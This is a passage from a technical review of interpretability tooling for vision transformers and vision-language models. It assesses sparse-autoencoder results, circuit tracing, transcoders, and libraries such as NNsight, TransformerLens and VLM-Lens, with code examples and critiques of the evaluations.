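| Typical probability of the correct class, before and after | 0.1157%, 0.1162% | 15.2%, 15.4% |

(The last row is e to the power of minus the loss, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities.)

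The CLIP column is strange even without the SAE. The intact model's loss is 6.762, hardly better than the 6.908 (ln 1000) from guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes, although CLIP is a good classifier.

The likely reason is a missing multiplier. CLIP compares an image with a sentence by cosine similarity s, and then multiplies the similarities by a learned number α, the logit scale, before turning them into probabilities:

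$$p_c = \frac{\exp(\alpha s_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} \exp(\alpha s_j)}$$

In OpenAI's models, α is about 100. Without it, the logits could only range from −1 to 1, and the probabilities would stay nearly equal. Even a perfect model, with a similarity of 1 for the right class and −1 for the other 999, would have a loss of 4.91.

The claim that the evaluation left out α is an inference, but the numbers fit it well. Pach and colleagues measured CLIP similarities in a different model and found an average of 0.283 between ImageNet images and their class names, and 0.185 for random pairs. With α = 1, that gap of about 0.10 implies a loss of roughly 6.81, close to the 6.76 in Prisma's table.

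The loss after zeroing is also consistent with raw cosines (α = 1). With the class token set to zero, CLIP produces the same 1,000 similarities for every image. If their standard deviation is σ, the loss on a balanced test set is roughly ln 1000 + α²σ²/2. The table's 6.9086 is only 0.0008 above ln 1000, so ασ is about 0.04, a reasonable spread for raw cosines. If α were 100, the cosines would have to be almost identical for all 1,000 class names.

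The omission changes what the loss measures. With α = 1, the loss is close to ln 1000 minus the gap between the right class's similarity and the average over all classes. An SAE can widen that gap and still make the model confuse similar classes. Suppose the right class has a similarity of 0.30, its closest rival 0.29 and all others 0.185. After reconstruction, the right class rises to 0.305 and the rival to 0.31. The unscaled loss falls from 6.793 to 6.788, an apparent improvement, but the model now picks the wrong class. With α = 100, the loss rises from 0.32 to 0.98.

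The 103% means that the reconstruction raised the average similarity gap by about 0.004, which doesn't establish that CLIP classifies better. Repeating the evaluation with α and also reporting accuracy would take little work.

DINO's improvement of 0.016 is small but more convincing, because its losses are on a normal scale. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise, which is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations. The SAE was trained and tested on ImageNet, so it may discard information irrelevant to those 1,000 classes, which would hurt on other images. Alternatively, the classifier attached to DINO may be overconfident, in which case making its scores less extreme would lower the loss without improving accuracy. Testing on a different dataset would check the first explanation. Rescaling the scores with and without the SAE, each by its best temperature (a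 single divisor), would check the second.

### Class-token latents that never fire

In Prisma's ReLU SAEs for class tokens, the share of latents that ever fire rises from 4% at layer 0 to nearly 100% at layer 11. Most of this pattern is probably due to the architecture rather than to failed training in the early layers.

The class token enters layer 0 as the same vector for every image, so an SAE could reconstruct it there perfectly with its bias alone. After layer 0's attention and MLP, the token differs between images, but only in what one round of attention could collect from raw patches. About 2,000 of the SAE's 49,152 latents (4%) may be enough to describe that. By layer 11, the token has to contain the information CLIP uses to represent the image, so there is far more to encode. The rise in the class token's L0 around layers 6 and 7 is consistent with this explanation.

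A 64-fold dictionary wastes space on class tokens from early layers. A high share of live latents at layer 11 does not prove that the dictionary is good, because a latent counts as alive if it fires at all, even if the images that activate it have nothing in common.

### Steering CLIP with a latent

If a latent stands for a concept, then turning it up should push the model's output toward that concept. *Steering CLIP’s vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* measures this with a vocabulary of 5,000 possible concept names. The team fixes one latent at a chosen strength on every token and compares CLIP's probabilities over the vocabulary before (P) and after (P̃). A latent's steerability is the sum of squared changes, averaged over images:

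$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \sum_{v} \big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

If steering moves all the probability to one word, S is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten words, S is about 0.1, the team's threshold.

Of the 49,152 latents in a layer-11 SAE, 12,000 were tested at a strength of 150. Of these, 1,322 (11%) passed the threshold, and around 100 moved all the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon". These results require a different scale from the one Prisma's loss table seems to use, because with raw cosines and 5,000 words, no word could have a probability above 0.15%.

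The team chose a strength of 150, which is very high, because larger values changed nothing further. This suggests that the added direction had by then outweighed the information from the image. The test therefore shows which word a latent's direction points to when almost nothing else affects CLIP's output. It is weaker evidence of what the latent does at the strengths it normally reaches.

Steering a quarter of the SAE's latents in layer 11 reached about 550 of the 5,000 concepts, while steering a quarter of the layer's neurons reached about 50. But a quarter of the latents is 12,000 and a quarter of the neurons is only 192, which works out to about one concept for every 22 latents and one for every 4 neurons. The SAE reached more concepts because it has many more directions to choose from, which is still useful to someone who needs a direction for a specific concept.

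The team then used the latents to remove unwanted associations. They chose latents that fire more strongly on images with a certain attribute, set them to zero and measured accuracy, especially on the group of images where the model does worst.

| Task | Latents removed | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: gender in celebrity photos | blond hair | 77.78% | 81.11% | 7 and 8 |
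| Waterbirds: water or land bird, with misleading backgrounds | background | 22.43% | 24.61% | 2 |

These gains come from a small number of images. The CelebA percentages are all consistent with a test set of 720 images, 180 of them in the worst group, so the improvement would be six images. The Waterbirds figures are consistent with a group of 642 images and a gain of 14. The team also reports the best SAE for each layer, so some of the gain could be luck. When they allowed accuracy on other groups to fall by up to 4%, the best results were much higher, at 86.67% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds.

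The strongest result is for typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object and CLIP identifies the object by that word. The team removed 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy on the three test sets rose from 0.66 to 0.72, from 0.63 to 0.67 and from 0.54 to 0.79. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that adds a learned token to the text prompt, reached 0.73, 0.66 and 0.83, so the SAE alone did better only on the second set, by 0.01. Users can combine the two methods because Defense-Prefix changes the text side and the SAE changes the image side. Together they reached 0.73, 0.67 and 0.88.

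### Scoring whether a latent has one meaning

Researchers usually judge a latent by looking at the images that activate it most. Pach and colleagues replaced this with a number, the monosemanticity score (MS). For latent k, they rescale its activations over a large set of images to run from 0 to 1, and take a weighted average of how similar the images are to each other:

$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

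Here ã is the rescaled activation, and s is the cosine similarity between two images' embeddings from a separate model, DINOv2. A pair of images gets a large weight only if both activate the latent strongly.

To check the score against human judgment, they asked 71 people 1,000 questions and collected three answers to each. For each question, people saw two sets of images and chose the one more focused on a single concept. The majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6%, little better than chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score is therefore good for separating latents with a clear concept from jumbled ones, but poor for ranking latents with similar scores.

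On CLIP ViT-L/14, the best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01 on this metric, while the best SAE latent scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Part of this gap comes from the formula. An original neuron has some value on every image, and after rescaling, most of those values lie in the middle of the range. Every pair of images then gets a substantial weight, so the score ends up near the average similarity of the whole dataset, even if the neuron's top images all show parrots. An SAE latent is exactly zero on most images, so pairs that include those images get no weight. A fairer test would compare both on the same number of top images.

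The best score in a layer is also a weak summary, because a latent that fires on only two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1.00, and such latents become more likely as the dictionary grows. All the 64-fold dictionaries have a best score of 1.00. The distribution over all latents is more informative. Even in a dictionary with no more entries than the layer has dimensions, about 90% of latents score higher than the original neurons. Scores improve up to a 4-fold dictionary and then decline. The 64-fold dictionary, the expansion that Prisma uses, scores worse overall than the smallest.

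Sparser dictionaries also score higher but explain less of the variance. Explained variance is 31.3% with one active latent per class token, 66.8% with 20, and 74.9% with 50. Class tokens can therefore be represented with GPT-2-like sparsity if losing a third of the variance is acceptable.

For their steering tests, Pach and colleagues trained an SAE on patch tokens from layer 22 and inserted it between CLIP and the language model in LLaVA. They tried 100 latents and used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the answers. They compared SAE steering with DiffMean, which steers along the difference between two average activations.

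| | SAE latent | DiffMean |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: the concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Insertion: the answer still follows the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Insertion: both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppression: the concept disappears | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Suppression: unrelated content stays | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Suppression: both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The latents are no better at adding or removing a concept, but they do much less damage to everything else, which is more useful. They still fail in about half the cases. Pach and colleagues also found that a latent for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog, and that some latents with clear images have no visible effect on the text.

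### From latents to circuits

Kim and colleagues used SAEs to follow a decision through the whole network. They trained Top-K SAEs on the residual stream of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then labelled about 6,600 latents by hand, 200 per layer.

In a blind test, both the team and 16 people from outside the field found latents easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. Latents in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some responded to things like the gap between two objects. Latents in the early layers make sense only at the level of patches. One responds to L-shaped corners, but not when the corner falls across a patch boundary. This would be hard to notice from whole images, which researchers usually use to display latents.

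Their residual replacement model links latents in neighbouring layers into a graph. To estimate how much latent u affects the output m through a later latent d, it uses gradients:

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where u′ is the latent's median activation. Starting from the last layer, the method keeps the k latents that matter most for the chosen class, then the k latents in the layer before that matter most for those, and so on. It averages each latent over all tokens, which makes the computation about 200 times faster. The user loses track of where in the image anything happens.

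For a photo of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit starts with latents for green, adds round shapes at layer 6 and round fruit at layer 8, and reaches a latent for Granny Smith apples at layer 9. Another circuit builds a curve detector from line detectors, much as earlier researchers found in a convolutional network.

Kim and colleagues tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images. Faithfulness is the share of the class score that remains when the model keeps only the circuit.

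| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Latents, standard gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Latents, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

Correcting the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers, adds 20 to 30 points, and using latents instead of neurons adds 33 to 50. The 94.1% is an average over circuits of many sizes, so it is weak evidence about the small circuits in the illustrations, which have three latents per layer. A second measure, the share of the score lost when the circuit is removed, is nearly useless here because removing random latents already eliminates 78% to 90% of the score.

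The debiasing test gives better evidence that the small circuits contain something real. ImageNet's freight cars often have graffiti, and the circuit for one such photo included a graffiti latent. For each of seven classes, the team used one image to find a similar latent, then removed it. The model's score for telling real objects from images with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its accuracy fell by just 0.001. SpuFix, which uses all of a class's training images, reached 0.917, so removing one latent per class achieved about 80% of SpuFix's improvement.

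### Replacing the MLPs

Kim and colleagues' graph skips over the attention and MLP steps. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, modelled the MLPs directly. In a cross-layer transcoder, the latents of each layer help to predict that layer's MLP output and those of all later layers:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} \mathbf{z}_i\, W_{\text{dec}}^{i \to j}$$

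The design comes from work on language models, where researchers use it to trace how early features influence later ones. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained such transcoders for CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 on three image collections, with 128 active latents per token and layer in the Top-K versions. On average, the transcoders explained between 85% and 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. ViT-B/16 was easier to reconstruct than ViT-B/32, and the team suggests this is because smaller patches contain less to describe. The difference supports the idea that large patches are one cause of Prisma's high L0, although the two CLIP models also differ in other ways.

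The harder test replaces CLIP's MLPs with the transcoders, so errors in one layer feed into the next. The table gives accuracy for ViT-B/32, with ordinary transcoders first and cross-layer ones second.

| Test set | Original model | CLS only, all 12 layers | All tokens, layers 7 to 11 | All tokens, all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.40%, 61.74% | 61.10%, 62.08% | 53.89%, 51.12% |
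| COCO | 43.12% | 43.22%, 43.36% | 42.96%, 43.10% | 39.54%, 39.12% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.46%, 80.86% | 80.02%, 80.44% | 70.10%, 68.90% |

Replacing the MLPs with transcoders for the class token alone does not reduce accuracy, but this is an easy test. The other 49 tokens still pass through the original MLPs, and the class token collects its information from them. A useful comparison would be how much accuracy drops when the class token's MLP outputs are replaced with their averages. If that drop were also small, the transcoders would not need to reproduce the MLP outputs closely to preserve accuracy.

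With all tokens and all layers, the model loses 4 to 12 points, and the ordinary transcoders do slightly better on all three test sets. The ordinary set is also much smaller, with about 226 million weights at 12,288 latents per layer. At the same width, a cross-layer transcoder needs 78 decoders and about 850 million weights, nearly ten times as many as the ViT itself.

Some of the replaced models were more accurate than the original, a result similar to Prisma's on loss. A missing logit scale can't be the cause here, because it doesn't affect accuracy. But the differences are small. On ImageNet-100, the replaced model scored 80.86% and the original 80.42%, a difference of 22 images if the test set has the usual 5,000. Chatzoudis and colleagues also describe the evaluation as using "the same test splits used for training CLTs", so the transcoders may have been trained on the test images.

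Better reconstruction also did not always mean better accuracy. On ImageNet-100 with ViT-B/32, the Top-K version explained slightly more variance than the JumpReLU version (89.95% against 89.76%) but was less accurate with everything replaced (68.90% against 71.60%). JumpReLU is an activation function with a learned threshold for each latent. Gohil and colleagues found that different quality measures for vision SAEs can disagree, and that most of the variation in scores comes from the choice of vision model.

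The cross-layer version also breaks down each MLP output by source layer. For patch tokens, most of the output at each layer comes from that layer's own latents, while for the class token it comes from many earlier layers. To test the breakdown, the team removed the highest-scoring source from the reconstruction of the last MLP's output. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 80.54% to 74.94%, and keeping only the top four sources left it at 80.56%. The CIFAR-100 results are less clear, because keeping the top four gave 59.96%, hardly better than the 59.68% after removing the top one. A comparison with removing a random source would make these numbers easier to interpret.

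### Who used a shared library

Only the CLIP steering study is closely connected to Prisma. Most of its team worked on the library, and its SAEs match Prisma's in model size, dictionary size, initialisation and batch size, so it almost certainly used the same code. Pach et al. and Kim et al. trained their own SAEs and published separate repositories. Chatzoudis et al. trained even their ordinary transcoders from scratch, a year after Prisma had released such transcoders for every layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32.

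Prisma's released SAEs cover only CLIP ViT-B/32 and DINO ViT-B. Pach and colleagues needed ViT-L/14, the encoder inside LLaVA, and Kim and colleagues needed DINOv2 and a supervised ViT. Even with library support for these models, both groups would still have had to train their own dictionaries, since each model needs a separate one.

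## General intervention frameworks take in images, 2024 to 2026

Prisma's HookedViT is a separate implementation of the vision transformer, so someone has to convert a model's weights before Prisma can load it. NNsight, and TransformerLens since version 3.0, keep the original model and wrap it in code that gives access to its activations. Researchers can use NNsight to study image models that its developers never planned for, but they need to know how the model's original code is organised.

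### A trace in NNsight

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, presented NNsight as a library for intervening on any PyTorch model. NNsight wraps each of the model's modules, including nested ones, in an object called an Envoy, which exposes the module's `.input` and `.output`. The user reads or changes these inside a `with model.trace(...)` block.

The activations don't exist until the model runs, so current versions of NNsight capture the code in this block and run it alongside the forward pass. Suppose the block edits the output of layer 6 and then saves the class scores. The user's code waits for layer 6 to finish, makes the edit, and waits again while the model runs the remaining layers on the edited activation. `.save()` then keeps the scores for use after the block. NNsight discards unsaved values to limit memory use.

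A block therefore has to use modules in the order the model runs them. Once the code has waited for layer 11, it can't edit layer 3 in the same pass.

The 2024 version of NNsight recorded the user's operations as an "intervention graph" and ran the graph together with the model, either locally or on another computer. If the user adds `remote=True`, NNsight runs the experiment on the servers of the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) and returns only the saved values. This helps most with very large models. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a language model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory for its weights alone. A ViT-B needs about 350 megabytes and runs on a laptop. NDIF hosts only a predefined set of models, so a researcher can't assume that it has a particular image encoder.

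NNsight's scan mode is more useful for small image models. It runs the model on "fake" tensors, which have a shape but no data, to show what each module takes and returns before the full run. This can catch code that treats a tuple as a tensor, a common problem with handwritten hooks.

By version 0.6, NNsight also had wrappers for vision-language models and diffusion models. A vision-language wrapper has to turn an image and a prompt into the inputs the model expects. Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise over many steps, and the same modules run at every step, so an edit has to specify both the module and the step. An image encoder doesn't need a special wrapper, because NNsight can run any PyTorch model locally, according to the package page for version 0.6.2, NDIF's *nnsight*.

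Code from the 2024 paper is unlikely to run unchanged because it uses version 0.2 syntax, and NDIF had reached version 0.8.4 by June 2026.

### Removing one head from an ordinary ViT

Zeroing one attention head's output at the class token is a good test of these libraries, because a head is smaller than a module in most code. In HookedViT, the user sets one slice of `blocks.11.attn.hook_z` to zero. With NNsight and Hugging Face's ViT-B/16, the same experiment looks like this:

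```
vit = ViTForImageClassification.from_pretrained("google/vit-base-patch16-224")
model = NNsight(vit)
dense = model.vit.encoder.layer[11].attention.output.dense

with model.trace(pixels):                  # pixels: a preprocessed image
    dense.input[:, 0, 256:320] = 0         # token 0 is CLS; head 4
    scores = model.output.logits.save()
```

The `dense` layer multiplies the heads' outputs by the output matrix. Its input has 768 numbers per token, with the 12 heads' outputs side by side, so head h occupies columns 64h to 64h + 63. Setting head 4's columns to zero removes exactly what that head adds to the residual stream.

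Activation patching needs only one more image. If `pixels` contains a dog photo followed by a cat photo, the user can copy the dog's 64 numbers into the cat's row:

```
dense.input[1, 0, 256:320] = dense.input[0, 0, 256:320]
```

Both images go through the model in a single forward pass. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues patch between two language prompts in the same way.

None of this code depends on NNsight having any support for images. The user supplies that knowledge, and some mistakes won't cause an error.

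The user has to calculate the width of a head, for example, from the configuration, because `dense` doesn't show it. The defaults are 768 dimensions and 12 heads, according to Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer (ViT)*. Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google, uses a SigLIP encoder with 1,152 dimensions and 16 heads, so each head has 72 columns. In that encoder, columns 256 to 319 would contain the last 32 columns of head 3 and the first 32 of head 4. The same line would also edit a patch token, since SigLIP has no class token.

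Module names can also be misleading. Every layer of Hugging Face's ViT has two modules called `output`. The one inside the attention step returns only what attention adds to the residual stream, but the one at the end of the layer returns the MLP's output plus the residual stream. Setting the second one to zero to remove the MLP's output therefore erases the rest of the residual stream too. The MLP's output alone is one level down, at `output.dense`.

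Attention modules often don't return their attention patterns, but newer versions of NNsight let users access individual operations inside a module's code through `.source`. If the model uses a fused attention operation, they first have to select the slower "eager" version.

The location of the head's output also depends on which library the model came from:

| Code | Where to edit one head |
|---|---|
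| Hugging Face ViT | input of `vit.encoder.layer[11].attention.output.dense` |
| timm | input of `blocks[11].attn.proj` |
| OpenCLIP | inside PyTorch's attention function, with no separate module to edit |

OpenCLIP's attention module contains a layer called `out_proj`, but PyTorch never calls it. Instead, PyTorch passes the layer's weights to a function that carries out the whole attention step, so `out_proj` has no input to edit. The easiest solution is to load a Hugging Face conversion of the same CLIP model, in which `out_proj` runs as an ordinary layer.

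pyvene, another library for intervening on PyTorch models, represents an edit as a configuration entry that names a component and the change to make. This makes an intervention easier to save and share. For this task, the entry would again have to identify the input of `dense`, the class token and the right 64 columns, so it doesn't remove the need to know the model's code.

### TransformerBridge and its adapters

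TransformerLens 3.0 introduces TransformerBridge, a class that loads a model from Hugging Face and wraps it with common hook names. It uses an architecture adapter to find the parts of the model that correspond to each name. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* describes the adapter as a Python class containing configuration settings, a mapping from TransformerLens names to components, and rules for reshaping weights.

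Much of an adapter is a list of names, but it must also handle models' quirks. CodeGen, a language model for programming, stores its queries, keys and values in one matrix with four partitions, each in the order query, value, key. An adapter that assumed the usual order would swap the keys and values without causing an error. Cohere's language models multiply their final scores by a constant, 1/16 by default. According to TransformerLens' *supported_architectures package*, their adapter merges this constant into the output matrix.

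The new hook names follow the structure of the model. Each component has a `hook_in` and a `hook_out`, so the residual stream entering the first block is at `blocks.0.hook_in`, formerly `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`. An example in TransformerLens' source code shows that the queries have moved from `blocks.0.hook_q` to `blocks.0.attn.q.hook_out`. The old names still work as aliases. Larson expects to keep them throughout version 3 but may remove them in version 4. Since HookedViT uses the old names, code that has to run on both libraries should use them for now.

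TransformerBridge also leaves the Hugging Face weights unchanged. Users can call `enable_compatibility_mode()` to get the merged and centred weights that the old class produced by default. An SAE needs the same setting it was trained with.

The new default can also break older analysis code. A script for direct logit attribution might leave out γ, the scaling factors in the final layer norm, because the old library had already merged them into the output matrix. With unprocessed weights, the script would still run, but its results would be wrong.

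At release, TransformerBridge supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, most of them language models. In June 2026, the TransformerLens README still described the library as being for "Generative Language Models."

### Hooks inside the vision tower

TransformerLens took a first step toward handling images before the redesign, in version 2.13.0. That version changed the text-generation function and added support for LLaVA, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*. In version 3.0, the adapter covers the whole model. TransformerLens' *llava module* maps LLaVA's CLIP encoder, the two-layer projector that converts the encoder's output for the language model, and the language model itself. TransformerLens' *gemma3_multimodal module* does the same for Gemma 3, with SigLIP as the encoder.

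Developers often call the image encoder of such a model its vision tower. For vision research, the two most useful things to know about a framework are how much of this tower its hooks can access and whether a user can load it without a language model.

TransformerLens' *clip_vision_encoder module* lists hooks for the embeddings and the encoder's final output. For each layer of the encoder, it lists these aliases:

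| Hook | Activation |
|---|---|
| `hook_resid_pre`, `hook_resid_post` | residual stream entering and leaving the layer |
| `hook_attn_in`, `hook_attn_out` | input and output of the attention step |
| `hook_mlp_in`, `hook_mlp_out` | input and output of the MLP |

These hooks are enough to train an SAE on the residual stream, patch individual image tokens or remove a whole attention step. The list has no hooks for queries, keys, values, attention patterns or the outputs of single heads. An adapter can register additional submodules, so the loaded model's hook dictionary is the best place to check which hooks are available.

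With only these hooks, the user has to calculate head h's output from the attention step's input and subtract its contribution at the class token:

$$\mathrm{attn}'_0 = \mathrm{attn}_0 - \mathbf{z}_{0,h}W_O^h, \qquad \mathbf{z}_{0,h} = \sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_{0,h}\cdot\mathbf{k}_{j,h}}{\sqrt{64}}\right)\mathbf{v}_{j,h}$$

This takes about ten lines of code. A simpler option is to put a PyTorch hook on the attention module's `out_proj` layer, which works because Hugging Face's code still runs inside the wrapper. Either way, the user has to do model-specific work that common hook names should make unnecessary.

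The choice of layer matters too. LLaVA 1.5's CLIP encoder has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23, but the projector uses only the patch tokens from layer 22 and discards the class token. Zeroing a head's output at the class token in layer 22 or 23 therefore can't change LLaVA's text. The same edit in layer 21 can, because the patch tokens still attend to the class token in layer 22. A researcher who copied the edit from the last layer of a ViT classifier would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that the head is unimportant.

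Attention hooks would also require a lot of memory in some vision towers. Gemma 3's encoder divides an image into 4,096 patches and has 27 layers with 16 heads each. Storing its attention patterns for one image would take 29 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A hook for each head's output would use far less memory, since the heads in one layer together produce only 1,152 numbers per token.

The newer adapters vary in how much of the vision tower they cover:

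- For Qwen3.5, Hugging Face's code runs the vision computation, and the adapter in TransformerLens' *qwen3_5_multimodal module* supplies only the mapping for hooks and weights.
- TransformerLens' *gemma3n module* covers only the text part of Gemma 3n and leaves the vision and audio towers unwrapped. (The vision tower is a MobileNet, not a ViT.)
- The adapter for Florence-2, a Microsoft model that can caption images, treats the vision tower as a single component with nothing exposed inside it.

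TransformerBridge's adapter list from 29 May 2026 has no entry for a standalone ViT, CLIP or DINOv2 encoder. It does include the text encoder BERT and the audio encoder HuBERT, so TransformerBridge could already handle models that don't generate text.

Support for standalone ViTs came later. A September 2026 copy of the TransformerLens repository contains a change from about a month earlier called "ViT and AST model verification" (AST is an audio transformer). According to its description, which doesn't mention DINOv2 or CLIP, the developers verified "a few models" of each type. Users can look up a particular checkpoint in the library's list of supported models, `supported_models.json`.

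Users can also add a missing encoder. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how to register an adapter from another package without modifying the library. A group working on DINOv2 could thus write and share an adapter without waiting for the maintainers. The registered name has to match the architecture name in the model's Hugging Face configuration.

### Errors in the wrapper

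TransformerBridge keeps the original model, so its results mostly match those from running the model directly. However, it recalculates parts of attention in many language models so that it can attach hooks to them. It also switches some models from a fused attention operation to the eager one, which can cause small numerical differences.

Some differences were much larger. While adding Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, TransformerLens' developers found that the recalculated attention changed the model's scores by up to 13.6. The code rotated pairs of numbers to represent word positions, but it paired them as Llama does, and ERNIE pairs them differently. For Microsoft's BitNet, leaving out a normalisation step changed the scores by hundreds. The developers fixed both problems as they added the models. A standard ViT would not have ERNIE's problem, because it adds its position embeddings before the first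 layer.

Another bug could affect models whose attention code was otherwise correct. The wrappers stayed in training mode after the user switched the model to evaluation, so dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training, remained active in the recalculated attention. The same input could give different results when run twice, and a researcher might have mistaken this noise for the effect of an intervention. Hugging Face's ViT has a default dropout rate of zero, so it would not show the problem unless that setting was changed.

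The vision towers seem to have been tested less than the language models. The benchmark for individual components skips them. For Idefics3, another vision-language model, the developers report that the wrapped version's scores match the original's exactly, but only for the text path. They did run Florence-2 on an image, and it correctly described a red square. The Florence-2 change also fixed an error that had stopped some vision and audio towers from working on actual images or sound.

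Vision researchers can check these hooks by running a few images through the plain Hugging Face model with `output_hidden_states=True`. Its residual-stream activations should match the values at `hook_resid_post` in each layer.

### Choosing between a rewritten and a wrapped model

| | HookedViT | NNsight | TransformerLens 3.x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook names | the same for every supported ViT | the original code's names | common names where an adapter provides them |
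| Match with the original | depends on the conversion | runs the original code | runs the original code, with some attention recalculated |
| One head's CLS output | one slice of `hook_z` | columns in the output layer's input, if that layer runs as a module | no documented hook in the CLIP vision layers |
| Work for a new model | configuration and weight converter | none for the library; the user has to learn the module names | an adapter |
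| Where it runs | user's hardware | user's hardware, or NDIF for hosted models | user's hardware |

The difference in names matters most when someone compares several models. To test the same head edit on ten encoders with NNsight, a user must find the right module, head width and token position for each one. Someone who does this regularly will probably write functions to look these up, in effect building their own architecture adapter. HookedViT already has this information for the models it supports.

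Rewriting a model lets developers make every intermediate value available, including those that the original code calculates inside a fused operation. They need to test that the new version matches the original, but experience with attention in TransformerLens suggests that a wrapper that recalculates any values needs the same tests.

The work needed to add each model has also been changing. In a funding proposal, Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*, the project promised that users would be able to add a new architecture by configuring a single file. With version 3.0, Larson announced a tool that would use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft adapters. By September 2026, a single set of changes, with Claude Fable 5 listed as a co-author, had added more than 25 adapters. This makes broad coverage easier, but someone still has to compare the results with the original model, as ERNIE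 and BitNet show.

HookedViT is still the most convenient choice for work on individual heads in CLIP ViT-B/32, and Prisma's SAEs use its hook names. NNsight makes more sense for an encoder that no library supports yet. TransformerLens is more useful for studying the language model that receives the image, since its hooks are most detailed there.

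## Libraries for vision-language models, 2025 to 2026

In a vision-language model (VLM), a projector converts the image encoder's output into image tokens, vectors that the language model processes in one sequence with the prompt's text tokens. A hook on the language model returns activations for the whole sequence without marking which belong to image tokens or which part of the image each token came from, and this layout differs between models. VLM-Lens (2025) reads activations from many VLMs. Spectra (2026) supports fewer models but can edit their activations and locate their image tokens.

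### Finding the image in the prompt

LLaVA 1.5 has one of the simplest layouts. Its encoder divides an image into 24 × 24 patches, and the projector turns each patch token into one token for the language model, for a total of 576. According to Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation, the software that prepares the prompt inserts a placeholder for each image token, and the model replaces the placeholders with image vectors. In *Validating Attention Map Visualization for Visual Fading in LLaVA-1.5*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, a user finds the image by searching for the placeholder's ID, 32000, and counting 576 positions from there. A reply recommends looking up the ID in the tokenizer instead of hard-coding it.

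This approach doesn't carry over to other VLMs. Qwen2.5-VL uses a different ID, puts special marker tokens before and after the image, and uses more image tokens for larger images. SmolVLM can split an image into crops with text markers between them, so code that takes everything between the first and last image token would include those markers.

Qwen's projector also merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder tokens into one. A 28 × 28 encoder grid therefore becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 tokens in the language model. If the image starts at position s in the sequence, a token's position is

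$$\text{index} = s + \text{row} \times 14 + \text{column}$$

with rows and columns counted from 0. The last row is row 13, which covers s + 182 to s + 195. For an image that starts at position 15, these are positions 197 to 210.

Forgetting the merge can cause a silent error. On the encoder's grid, the last row would be at offsets 756 to 783, far beyond the 196 image tokens. PyTorch returns an empty slice for a range past the end of a tensor, so a patch there may change nothing, and the user may conclude that the last row doesn't matter. An encoder patch at row 3 and column 5 belongs to the merged token at row 1 and column 2, whose offset is 16. Using the unmerged offset, 3 × 28 + 5 = 89, would select row 6 and column 5 instead. (Inside the encoder, Qwen stores the four patches of each block next to one another, so the usual row-by-row formula doesn't work there either.)

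In the language models of LLaVA and Qwen, image tokens can't attend to later tokens, so an edit to the tokens for one row of the picture can affect the rows below it but not the rows above. If the image comes before the question, as it usually does, the image tokens have the same activations whatever the user asks.

### VLM-Lens and its database

*From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLM-Lens to give researchers a single way to extract activations from different VLMs. It supports 16 base models, including BLIP-2, InternVL, LLaVA, Molmo and Qwen2-VL, and more than 30 variants. Some models need conflicting versions of the same software, so VLM-Lens provides a separate list of packages for each. compling-wat's *vlm-competence-dev Documentation*, apparently from an earlier stage of the project, recommends a separate Python environment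 for every model and still marks CogVLM as pending.

The user writes a configuration file instead of a script:

```
architecture: blip2
model_path: Salesforce/blip2-opt-2.7b
input_dir: animal_photos/
prompt: "Which animal is this?"
output_db: animals.db
modules:
  - vision_model.post_layernorm
  - language_model.lm_head
```

VLM-Lens loads the model, prepares each image and prompt, and attaches PyTorch hooks to the modules listed at the end. It saves each module's output to an SQLite database, along with the image's path, the prompt and the module's name. In this example, one module belongs to the image encoder and the other to the language model. A command-line option lists a model's modules.

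"Any layer" here means any PyTorch module, identified by the model's own name for it, so values inside a fused attention operation cannot be extracted. Storage can also become a problem. At two bytes per number, one layer's output for a 620-token LLaVA prompt takes about 5 megabytes, or nearly 14 gigabytes for 2,690 images with one prompt each.

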